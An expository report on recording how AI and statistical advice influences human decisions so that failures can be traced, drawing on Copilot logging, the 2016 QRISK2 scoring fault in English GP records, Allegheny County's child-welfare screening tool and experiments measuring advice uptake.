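# Recording AI influence on human decisions so that later failures can be traced

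## What must be known to trace a failure back to AI advice

AI advice is any output of an AI system (a recommendation, score, draft, summary or answer) that a person may use in deciding or acting. Doctors, social workers, police officers, civil servants and programmers all work with such advice. To find out whether it contributed to a failure, an investigator has to connect what the system produced, what the person did and what happened afterwards. The provider, the organisation that supplies the AI system, may hold the record of the advice, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, usually holds the record of the action. The harm may also be a delayed failure, one that people notice long after the action that caused it. Risk calculators and statistical scores raised the same difficulty before AI assistants existed, and some of their delayed failures have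 since come to light.

In an invented case, a maintenance engineer at a water company finds a pump leaking where the shaft enters the casing. A mechanical seal should prevent this leak, and the stores hold two types that fit. She types the pump's model and symptoms into the company's AI assistant and asks which type to use. The assistant recommends the first, with a short explanation, and she fits it and closes the job. Fourteen months later the seal fails, water reaches the motor and the pump stops. An investigator opens the maintenance file and finds a part number, a date and the engineer's name, but no mention of the assistant.

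### The five links

Five links join the assistant's answer to the ruined motor, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Link | Where a record normally exists | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant produces the advice | The assistant's log | The wording, if the log holds only identifiers |
| 2. The screen shows it to the engineer | The same log, by inference | Whether she scrolled to the end |
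| 3. She takes it in | Nowhere | Everything |
| 4. She fits the seal | The work order in the maintenance system | Her reasons, and where they came from |
| 5. The seal fails | A later work order or an incident report | A pointer back to the earlier job |

A log is a time-stamped list of events that a system writes automatically. NIST's *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it in nearly the same way, as a chronological record of system activities. How much an assistant's log contains depends on the product. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, its workplace assistant, each log entry gives the user, the time, the application, the files that Copilot opened to prepare its answer, and the name and version of the model. The question and the answer appear as two identification numbers, and the published list of common fields has none for their text.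 The text is stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which Microsoft says compliance staff can search. The water company's investigator would therefore need both the log entry and the mailbox to establish what the assistant recommended.

If the log contains an answer, it presumably reached the screen, but the engineer may not have read it. According to a Microsoft training page, Copilot writes a separate type of entry when a user copies or exports a response. That entry is decent evidence that someone at least found the text worth copying. But an engineer who reads a part name off the screen and walks to the stores leaves no such entry.

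Usually only the engineer herself can report on the third link, and people are often unreliable on this point. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each idea. Participants had a chatbot's help at one stage, at both or at neither. About a week later, the researchers showed them their sentences and asked where each idea had come from. Participants who had done both stages alone were right an estimated 92.4% of the time. When the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, the figure was 37.7%. The question had only two answers, so in most of those cases people claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

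The engineer's situation is close to that last condition, since she writes up a machine's suggestion in her own words. The figure may overstate her difficulty, because forty similar ideas from one sitting are easier to confuse than one leaking pump, or understate it, because she has had fourteen months to forget.

The work order is the proper place to record the fourth link. It is a decision record, which is the record of one human decision: who decided, when, on what material, and what they did. JVWCD's *CMMS Vendor Demo Scenario #1*, which a water district uses to test maintenance software, describes almost the same job. A pump vibrates and leaks slightly, and staff must inspect it and replace the mechanical seal. The software has to open a work order from a code on the pump, attach the safety permit and the standard repair procedure, capture a photograph, reserve parts and notify the technician.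 Maintenance World (2013) lists the minimum a completed repair order should contain: the trade, the hours, a description, the materials, a cause code, the downtime and an assessment of the repair. These entries give a good account of what the engineer did, but none of them records the material on which she based her decision.

The failure itself normally produces a second work order, but the quality of its entries is a weakness. NIST slides on maintenance data include an order with a free-text note that a new stuffing box (the housing around a shaft seal) was already leaking again. The coded field for the type of failure read "Unknown". A search of the codes for leaks would miss that order and its reference to the earlier repair.

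### A system that acts by itself

Suppose instead that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks itself through software tools, had been running the pump and had raised its speed until the seal burst. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what such a system's activity log includes: the prompts, the information that came in from outside, the reasoning text that the model generated, and the final actions, all linked by time stamps and identifiers. No person comes between output and action, so the second and third links no longer apply, and the fourth is an entry in the same log as the first. An investigator does not have to establish that the output led to the action, because they are the same event. The log is still an imperfect guide to causes, because, as Ezell and colleagues warn, the reasoning text does not always match the process that led to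 the action.

When an engineer acts on AI advice, any record of the action is kept in a different system from the record of the advice, with its own job numbers and often its own administrators. Even if both records are accurate and complete, an investigator may be unable to link them.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this into a general criterion for yes-or-no findings about particular events. A record can establish that one event stood in a certain relation to another only if it contains the relation as well as the events, and identifies the events as being of the kind the law cares about. In Janssen's example, a firm has two software agents. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. An ordinary log shows that the first agent read the documents and the second sent a message.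 It does not show whether information from the documents reached the message, however well the log is protected against tampering.

The chat entry and the work order are in the same position. Janssen lists "human transfer between screens" among the flows that go unrecorded unless someone builds in a way to capture them, and the engineer's walk from her screen to the stores is one such flow. So far, only argument supports the criterion, because Janssen describes a test with three panels of experts but reports no results.

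### Audit trail, provenance and influence

An audit trail is a set of linked logs and decision records from which an outsider can reconstruct the sequence from advice to outcome. NIST's definitions of *audit trail* include a similar requirement that the record be sufficient to reconstruct the events leading to an operation.

Other sources define an audit trail differently. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term for a tamper-evident ledger of how organisations build, choose, adapt, approve and deploy a language model. In its example, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives, months after launch, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which settings and on whose approval. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration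 files, development tools and email threads. Most of this concerns the first link. TechTarget, a trade publisher, uses "audit trail" only for the ordinary record of who did what and when, and calls for an additional "decision trail" showing what the reviewer saw, what they accepted, rejected or edited, and who owned the final decision. These additions matter most for tracing a failure because they concern the links between the screen and the action.

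Provenance is information about where a piece of text, data or code came from and what people or systems did to it. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), the introduction to a web standard for provenance, says it can be used to judge whether a thing is reliable. The engineer's work order would have included provenance if it had carried the identification number of the assistant's answer.

Influence here means the difference between what a person did with the advice and what she would have done without it. The web standard uses the word in a weaker sense. In the definition that Open Provenance (2016) reproduces, influence is the capacity of one thing to have an effect on another. If the engineer already had the first type of seal in her hand when she read the answer, the answer had that capacity but may have made no difference. Showing that she read it would therefore not have proved influence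 in the first sense.

### Available, consulted, decisive

"The engineer used AI" can mean that the assistant was available to her, that she consulted it, or that it changed her decision. A licence and a user account show that it was available. A log entry shows that she consulted it and that it replied. To show that the reply changed her decision, an investigator needs evidence that she would otherwise have fitted the second type of seal, and system logs don't record what she would have done without the reply.

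People easily mistake evidence that an AI tool was consulted for evidence that it influenced a decision. In a second hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital's safety office notices late follow-up of abnormal test results and finds that in many of the cases the doctor had used an AI tool to draft the visit note. This establishes that the doctors used the tool, but the office still has to find out whether a draft left out a follow-up that the doctor would have ordered without it. Omissions are especially hard to trace because the file contains no recommendation to compare with the doctor's action.

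A person can consult AI advice without being influenced by it, and an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives some idea of how often. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians a set of difficult written cases and showed them AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. When physicians saw a single recommended treatment, their decision matched it 26.8% of the time. Physicians without advice chose the same treatment 8.0% of the time. If the advice drove nobody away from that treatment, roughly three in ten of the matches would have happened anyway, and nothing in an individual file would show which ones.

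Mismatches between advice and action are just as hard to interpret. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring plan, one step away in fluids or in drugs that raise blood pressure, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. That difference alone was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was good, however, physicians chose neighbouring plans less often than they did without advice, and the contrast between the two situations was clear. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians were adapting weak advice into something better. By the standard of an expert panel, 56.3% of their decisions were optimal, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. One participant reported spending more time thinking about the patient, as if someone were watching. A hospital that counted every difference between advice and action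 as a rejection would record no influence in these cases, and it would be wrong about some of them.

The same is true at the water company. If the engineer fitted the recommended seal, she may have already chosen it before she asked the AI. If she fitted the other seal, the AI's answer might still have led her to check the manual, where she changed her mind. Measuring influence requires comparing many decisions, so a single work order is not enough.

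### What delay destroys

The retention period, which is how long an organisation must or may keep a record before deleting it, normally runs from the day the question was asked, regardless of when the pump fails. A legal hold stops the deletion of Copilot messages, but someone has to suspect a problem before placing one, and nobody at the water company does for fourteen months. During that time, the evidence deteriorates in several ways.

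- Records expire. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for 180 days by default, so the entry for the engineer's question would vanish about eight months before the failure, although Microsoft lets customers keep audit logs for up to ten years if they arrange it beforehand.
- Staff leave. The company may still be able to search the engineer's old mailbox for her questions, but her reasons leave with her.
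- Memories fade. Zindulka and colleagues found serious confusion about the source of an idea after one week, and the investigator is asking after sixty.
- The provider replaces the AI system. Replay, which means running the same system again on the same input to see what it would have advised, requires the model version and the software environment of the original day, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and by then the provider may have withdrawn both.
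- Other causes accumulate. Over fourteen months someone may have run the pump dry or misaligned its shaft, so even an engineer who says plainly that she followed the assistant cannot establish that the other seal would have lasted.

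## Wrong heart-risk scores in English general practice, 2009 to 2016

English general practices usually keep a patient's heart-risk score in the same file as the prescription that follows it, whereas the water company kept the assistant's answer and the repair in different systems. When some of these scores were found to be wrong in 2016, the health service could list the patients who might have received them, in some cases seven years earlier, but working out which patients the error had harmed was much harder.

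The scores came from QRISK2, a statistical formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. It is not an AI assistant. It calculates this chance, as a percentage, from facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and certain diagnoses. The same version always gives the same percentage for the same facts.

### How doctors used the score

The score matters mainly because NICE, which writes treatment guidance for the health service, recommends a risk threshold for offering statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). The threshold was a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014, when NICE lowered it to 10%.

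Finnikin, Willis and colleagues (2021), in *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention*, studied statin prescribing after 686,560 cholesterol tests between 2012 and 2016, all in patients who had never taken a statin. The practices used a record system that did not have the fault, so the results give a fair picture of how general practitioners (GPs) responded to scores unaffected by it. The patient's record contained a QRISK2 score after 21.4% of the tests. The score, when there was one, was the best predictor of whether the patient started a statin within 60 days; otherwise, the best predictor was total cholesterol.

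However, doctors did not follow the score mechanically. When a recorded score was high enough for NICE to recommend a statin, the patient started one within 60 days in only 19.2% of cases, compared with 1.5% when the score was too low. The data do not show why so few patients started the drug. Some doctors may not have offered it, and some patients may have refused it or put off deciding. About seven in ten patients who started a statin had no recorded score.

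### The fault

The company TPP supplies SystmOne, a record system that about 2,600 GP practices were using in 2016. GPs enter diagnoses and test results in it as codes. TPP gave its account of the fault in Digital Health News' *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). The calculator, developed by another company, ClinRisk, used a coding scheme called Read 2, while SystmOne used one called CTV3. Some codes were missing from the calculator before TPP integrated it, and errors in matching Read 2 codes to CTV3 codes made the problem worse.

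A wrong score could then arise as follows:

1. The GP opened the calculator inside SystmOne.
2. The software looked in the patient's record for the codes it recognised, and filled in the calculator's form from them.
3. Where a code was missing or wrongly matched, the form contained a false statement about the patient.
4. The formula worked correctly on the false statement and returned a wrong percentage.
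5. The wrong percentage went into the patient's record.

If a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the score, and the software did not recognise the code for it, the form would not show the condition and the score would be too low. This example is a guess at the kind of error involved, because the published accounts do not name the codes.

The doctor would have seen an ordinary percentage on the screen. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed clinical software, points out that when a serious error of this kind reaches a clinician, she must identify it and deliberately counteract it to avoid harming the patient. But she would have very little reason to suspect that a score of 8% should have been 12%.

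In *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to GPs in June 2016, Geddes explained that the errors arose when the calculator was "pre-populated" from the record, or when a practice used QRISK2 scores to search its records for patients. If the doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's data and medical history, the calculator did not use the code matching, so the fault could not affect the score. The web version of QRISK2 did not have the fault either.

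Typing numbers in by hand also carries risks. *Interactive numerals*, a paper on how software handles typed numbers, includes screenshots from October 2016 in which the web version accepted invalid numbers and returned a normal-looking result with no warning. Still, the 2016 incident made at least one supplier, Ardens, wary of automatic filling. Its support page for GP practices, *QRISK3 calculator*, cites the incident as a reason for caution about running the successor to QRISK2 inside record systems.

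An investigator deciding which old scores to distrust would want to know whether the software or the doctor had filled in the form. The recorded score probably did not include this information. The current NHS code set, reproduced in OpenCodelists' *QRISK2 and QRISK3 cardiovascular risk score codes*, has one code for a QRISK2 score and one for a QRISK3 score, and neither indicates where the inputs came from. SystmOne may have kept a separate log of how doctors used the form, but the public documents on the incident mention none.

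### Discovery and the patient lists

Pop-up messages warned of possible inaccuracy before the errors were officially discovered. GP leaders told Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that the messages had been appearing for some months. TPP identified the mapping errors in April 2016 and reported them to the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which handled data for the health service. According to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016), the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, learned of the problem on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. It then directed TPP to disable the calculator. Digital Health News' *TPP contracts under review while QRisk2 issue is resolved* (2016) reported that the Department of Health paused negotiations on new contracts with the company in late May.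 On 9 June the MHRA (2016) confirmed that TPP had fixed the problem.

GPs began receiving lists of patients on 29 April. The first lists covered only scores given since October 2015, although some of the faults dated from 2009. Fuller lists followed on 9 June. Finding patients who had since moved to a practice with a different record system required a separate search. The Information Centre sent each of these patients' NHS number, old score and newly calculated score to their new practice on 16 and 29 June.

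Geddes's letter set out four groups for GPs to review, in order of priority:

1. patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had scored below 20% but had a condition that called for statins anyway
2. patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%
3. patients on statins whose score had gone from 10% or more to below 10%
4. patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more

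Published figures for the number of patients vary, partly because they come from different stages of the search.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | About 20 patients per GP partner (Pulse) | The first lists, with scores since October 2015 |
| June 2016 | Up to 260,000 (NHS England, in Pulse) | Scores going back to 2009 |
| June 2016 | 260,000 to 270,000 (TPP, in Digital Health News) | The same period |
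| Early 2017 | Closer to 300,000 (NHS England, in Pulse) | A later estimate, with no reason given for the rise |

The June figures are estimates of how many patients' records practices might have to check, not of how many patients received the wrong treatment. The total of 260,000 appears to come from multiplying 100 patients per practice by 2,600 practices. TPP expected that the error had pushed only a "handful" of patients across a treatment threshold. GP leaders expected many more consultations than that. The MHRA described the overall risk to the affected patients as low.

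Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reported an NHS England warning that more than 1,000 of the 2,500 affected practices, about half, had not yet opened their lists. A later Pulse article dates this report to June 2016, but that is probably a mistake, because other coverage of the warning dates from August.

NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient they reassessed. This was about £650 for an average practice, or £1.95 million in total if 300,000 patients were affected. A practice had to review the record, tell the patient about any new plan and claim by 31 May 2017. It then had until 31 October, a year and a half after TPP found the fault, to start any treatment the patient needed.

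### Recalculating an old score

Tracing was possible because patients' records held the old scores and much of the information behind them, and because QRISK2 is a fixed formula. Anyone with the right inputs and version can rerun it and get the percentage that the doctor should have seen. This kind of replay is much harder with an AI assistant, because its answer to the same question can change from one run to the next.

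Even with a fixed formula, recalculating a score gives only an approximate result. Finnikin and colleagues recalculated QRISK2 from patient records and compared the results with the scores doctors had stored. Agreement was good (R² of 0.874, where 1 is perfect). But among 117,275 cases with a stored score, 36,264 were above the treatment threshold by the stored scores and only 32,495 by the recalculated ones, about a tenth fewer. These practices did not have TPP's fault, so a gap of that size can appear without it.

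One likely reason is that QRISK2 kept changing. According to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, its developers updated it every year. Over time they increased the number of smoking levels from two to five and made type 1 diabetes a separate item. Checking a 2010 score fairly therefore requires the 2010 version, but a stored score may not include its version number. The stored scores available to *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*, another study of GP records, came from a mixture of versions.

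Anyone who recalculates the scores must also decide which codes represent which facts, and can repeat the original mistake. LCBRU's *QRisk recalculation discussion*, a set of undated project notes from a heart research unit in Leicester, shows how easily this could happen. The researchers found that they had left out codes for measurements such as blood pressure and would have to search the coding scheme by hand for the rest. They also lacked codes for type 1 diabetes, a diagnosis that the software accepted and that affected the result. One of them asked ClinRisk why the requirement had changed.

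NHS England did not ask GPs to reconstruct the old scores. The new score on each list used the patient's most recent data because it was meant to guide treatment from 2016 onwards. That was sensible for patient care, but it made comparing the old and new scores a poor way to test what effect the fault had had.

If a man scored 8% in 2010 and 13% in 2016, his first score may have been wrong, or his risk may have risen because he was six years older. If the lists were based only on the two scores and current treatment, as the letter's four groups suggest, he could be on a list even if his doctor had entered every fact correctly in 2010.

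The change of threshold in 2014 complicates this further. Suppose the man's correct score in 2010 was 12%. Under the guidance then, 8% and 12% were both too low for a statin, so the error should have made no difference to his treatment. Yet he would be in the review, because correcting his score moved it from below 10% to between 10% and 20%. The error would have mattered only if his doctor was still relying on the old score after July 2014.

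The problem had no technical solution for patients already on statins, because the drug lowers cholesterol, which lowers the score. If a patient on statins now scored below 10%, the fault might have led to an unnecessary prescription, or the drug might have lowered her score. In advice attached to Geddes's letter, two of NHS England's clinical directors suggested that GPs tell such patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be, and that they could either stay on the statin or stop taking it and have their risk checked every year.

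Even a perfect reconstruction of the old score would not have shown what the doctor would have done with it. Grant Ingrams, deputy chair of a GPs' committee on IT, raised this as soon as the first lists went out, telling Pulse that GPs would have to work out "whether you would have made a different decision at the time". For most patients, whether the score had influenced the decision would have depended on a conversation several years earlier about cholesterol, lifestyle and the patient's own wishes.

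### Harm to a group and harm to one patient

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the evidence could show. It assumes that 1,000 people received scores that were too low, and that all of them would have taken a statin if the scores had been right. Their ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 10% without the drug and 7.5% with it.

- Without statins, 1,000 × 10% = 100 people have a heart attack or stroke.
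- With statins, 1,000 × 7.5% = 75 people do.
- The error is responsible for the difference, 100 − 75 = 25.
- The chance that any one of the 100 cases was due to the error is 25 ÷ 100 = 25%.

Without the error, 25 of the 100 patients would not have fallen ill. The other 75 would have fallen ill anyway, and the medical records don't show which patients are which. An investigator who judged each case separately, and blamed the error only where it was the more likely explanation, would not blame it in any of the 100 cases and would wrongly conclude that it had harmed nobody.

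Counting harm in a group also requires a large number of people. If researchers compared these 1,000 people with 1,000 similar people on statins, they would expect a difference of 25 cases, but chance could move the result by about 25 in either direction. With 10,000 people in each group, they would expect a difference of 250, and chance could move the result by about 80 in either direction.

The assumption that everyone would have taken a statin is optimistic. In the study by Finnikin and colleagues, only about one patient in five started one within 60 days of a score high enough to warrant it. If 200 of the 1,000 had done so, they would have had 15 heart attacks or strokes instead of 20. The error would then be responsible for 5 cases in 100, so the chance that it caused any one patient's heart attack or stroke falls from 25% to 5%. If the doctor had recorded deciding against a statin because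 of the low score, that chance would return to about 25%. No decision record could raise it much further, because it would still be uncertain whether the drug would have prevented that patient's case.

Nobody appears to have published a study of the harm the fault caused, but similar research suggests that one would be feasible. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* used British GP records to estimate the effects of statins by comparing patients who scored just below 20 with those who scored just above it, because people so close to the threshold should be much alike apart from their treatment. A study of the fault would need each patient's wrong score and the score a working calculator would have given on the same day.

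The lists from 2016 would be a poor starting point, because they were meant to prevent future harm. Someone whose score was too low in 2011 and who had a heart attack in 2014 would probably have been taking a statin by 2016, and so would not be in either of the two groups for people who had missed out on the drug. A patient who had died would have no care plan to review. When practices finished the work in 2017, they signed a declaration stating how many patients they had assessed and how many needed a consultation. The form had no space for patients who had already had a heart attack or stroke.

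## Whether a record can show that advice changed a decision

NHS England's patient lists showed each wrong heart-risk score beside a new one based on later data, so the difference between them reflected the patient's ageing as well as the error. A fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, left better evidence, because researchers could compare the score the tool displayed with a recalculated score for the same phone call, and with the decision that followed.

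### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending an investigator. The worker has the caller's account and can look up the family's history in public records. Since August 2016, she has also had a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, calculates from those records.

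*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. One model estimated the chance that a child would be placed in care outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child. The worker saw the highest score either model gave any child in the family. If a child's score for placement in care was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

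Some of the scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zeros where a family did have a history. The model then worked correctly on false inputs, much as QRISK2 had done. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

The county had kept the displayed scores and the input values behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with recalculated inputs and with the scores the model should have displayed. The recalculation was imperfect because case records change. For example, the person listed as the perpetrator may be someone else a month later. The stored scores were essential because the researchers could not reproduce the fault afterwards, and replaying the calculation would have given the correct score instead of the one the worker saw.

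The study covered January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded calls with no score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 calls.

| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score high enough for the label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Correct score high enough for the label, after the launch | 71% |
| Label displayed | 66% |
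| Label displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, other calls | Around 30% |

The workers did not simply follow the score. When the tool scored a family too low, they often sent an investigator anyway, and their suspicions were usually right. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

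However, these figures are weak evidence of how much the displayed score influenced the workers. If two calls both displayed a 12 but their correct scores were 12 and 18, the second family had a more worrying history, so workers might have treated the two calls differently even if they had never seen a score. A better test is to compare calls with similar correct scores and different displayed ones. By that test, the wrong scores made little difference. Among calls that should have carried the label, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

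That is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because they found no change in policy or in the kinds of calls at the time. Perhaps having a score made workers look harder at family history in general, including in cases where the score was wrong. Or perhaps there were too few badly wrong scores to show a difference. The individual call records cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not include workers' judgements from before they saw the score.

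This result is old and concerns the tool's first version, which Version 2 replaced in December 2018, according to Allegheny County's *developing predictive risk models support child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2019). The county's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use. An advocacy newsletter, PMC Intelligence Desk's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

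The workforce has probably changed too. The workers in the study had learned to screen calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would catch as many errors. Ten years after the launch, many of the county's call workers have presumably never screened calls without a score.

### Weight of advice

Laboratory researchers get round the missing judgement by asking for it. In what they call a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, sees some advice and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, describes this as a classic design that researchers on AI-assisted decisions have widely adopted. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

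weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the water company's engineer estimates that a seal will last 40 weeks. The assistant's estimate is 70, and she settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 15/30 = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

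The measure works well for estimates of this kind, but it fails in several situations that are common at work.

The weight of advice is the change in the engineer's estimate divided by the gap between the assistant's advice and her first estimate. If she and the assistant both begin at 40 weeks, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined. If they nearly agree, a small change in her final estimate changes the weight a lot. With a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final estimate of 43, the weight is 3, although she changed her estimate by only three weeks.

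**The decision is yes or no.** A call worker either screens a call in or does not, so if she disagrees with the tool at first, the weight of advice can only be 0 or 1. If she agrees at first, it is undefined. A worker who was certain at first and keeps her decision gets a 0, even if the advice left her barely convinced of it. *More Isn't Always Better* dealt with this by asking participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice.

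Researchers can also measure influence by varying the advice, without recording a person's first answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions had a large influence, although the review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

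Advice that only confirms a person's view can still affect what they do. A doctor who thinks a lump is harmless gives the same answer before and after reading that the AI agrees, but without the AI she might have ordered another scan or asked a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) measured a similar effect. In one of its studies, people without AI advice declined to give a judgement about 35% of the time, while people with it declined about 1% of the time. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate among people with advice to only about 7%. The weight of advice cannot measure this effect, because it can't be calculated when someone answers "I don't know".

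The formula also counts every change of mind as an effect of the advice, although some people change their minds simply because they look at the question again. The design used in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) could correct for this. Participants made financial decisions, and in some tasks they saw the message "No advice available" instead of advice. They then saw their first choice again and could change it. Changes made after that message would show how often people revise an answer without help.

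Other advice may also have caused a change of mind. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave participants forecasts from a single source in some rounds (a company's AI system, a personal AI system or a human expert) and from both AI systems together in others. Few workplaces can separate the sources this way. If the engineer also asked a chatbot on her phone, the company's log would contain only its own assistant's answer, and an investigator might credit that answer with a change that the chatbot caused.

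Outside the laboratory, an organisation has three main ways to find out what people would have done without the advice. It can ask for their answer before it shows the advice, withhold the advice at random in some cases, or compare similar cases afterwards.

### Asking for an answer first

If people record an initial answer for each decision before they see the AI's advice, an investigator can compare it with their final answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams working with AI, argues for having each team commit to a guess before it sees the AI's suggestions, so that researchers can compare the team's answers before and after.

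*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. One group wrote down its own assessment before consulting the AI, and the other consulted the AI from the start. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. Nobody could have separated those cases using only the final answers.

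The main drawback is that asking people for an answer before they see the advice may change their decision. The best evidence is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The others had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment, and they rarely revised that diagnosis afterward. They were less likely than the first group to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it.

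Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier studies with members of the public had mixed results. In one, answering before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved people's predictions. In another it made no difference, and in a third it led people to rely less on wrong advice.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before consulting the AI averaged 82% overall and those who began with the AI averaged 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who began with the AI did 8.9% better, which is less likely to be due to chance. If this result holds elsewhere, a hospital that asked doctors to answer first to improve its records could make some decisions slightly worse.

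It would also record a different kind of decision. If people resist advice more once they have committed to an answer, the influence measured this way will be smaller than in ordinary work, where the advice is often on the screen from the start. A first answer is good evidence about the decision it belongs to, but weaker evidence about decisions the same doctor made last year without that step.

Other drawbacks are smaller. Answering first took the veterinary radiologists no extra time. Everett and colleagues found a difference of 57 seconds a case, which could have been chance. When they excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. All six were supposed to answer first, but some had pasted only the case into the AI and left out their own assessment. If doctors skip steps in a supervised one-hour session,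 busy staff will too, and some may ask the AI before they fill in the box for their "own" answer.

The doctor's first answer can also affect the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment, but the instruction did not work well. The AI's answer overlapped completely with the doctor's in 48% of cases when it could see the doctor's answer, and in 3% when it could not. In the log, advice shaped by the doctor's view looks like independent confirmation. The obvious remedy is to store the doctor's answer where the AI cannot read it until it has given its advice.

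People may also behave differently because someone else can see the record. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) recorded workers' first choices and their final answers after an AI recommendation. Workers relied on the AI less when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they used it. The drop was as large as if the unobserved group had rejected 14% of the recommendations it accepted. When the advice is good, staff may therefore turn down useful help to protect their reputations.

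There is little evidence so far that the extra step of giving a first answer makes people better at judging for themselves later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of practising checks on health claims. One group got the AI's answer immediately, while another committed to a view and saw evidence before getting it. About eight days later, the 474 who returned judged new claims without an AI answer, and the study detected no advantage for the group that had seen evidence first. The two conditions also differed in several other ways, so the study is only a weak test of whether giving a first answer helps.

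### Withholding advice at random

An organisation that does not want to interrupt its staff can hide the advice from them in a random selection of cases. The cases with and without advice should then be alike on average, so any difference in the decisions that is too large to be chance is due to the advice.

The selection of unassisted cases has to be random. In one test in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, the AI helped with the first four claims and was absent for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. The unassisted claims always came last, so part of the fall might be due to tiredness rather than the loss of the AI.

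*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in child protection in a large Colorado county, using a tool similar to Allegheny's. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. When a family first came up, a computer randomly determined whether the team could see its risk score. That assignment stayed the same if someone reported the family again during the trial. The study followed 4,681 children.

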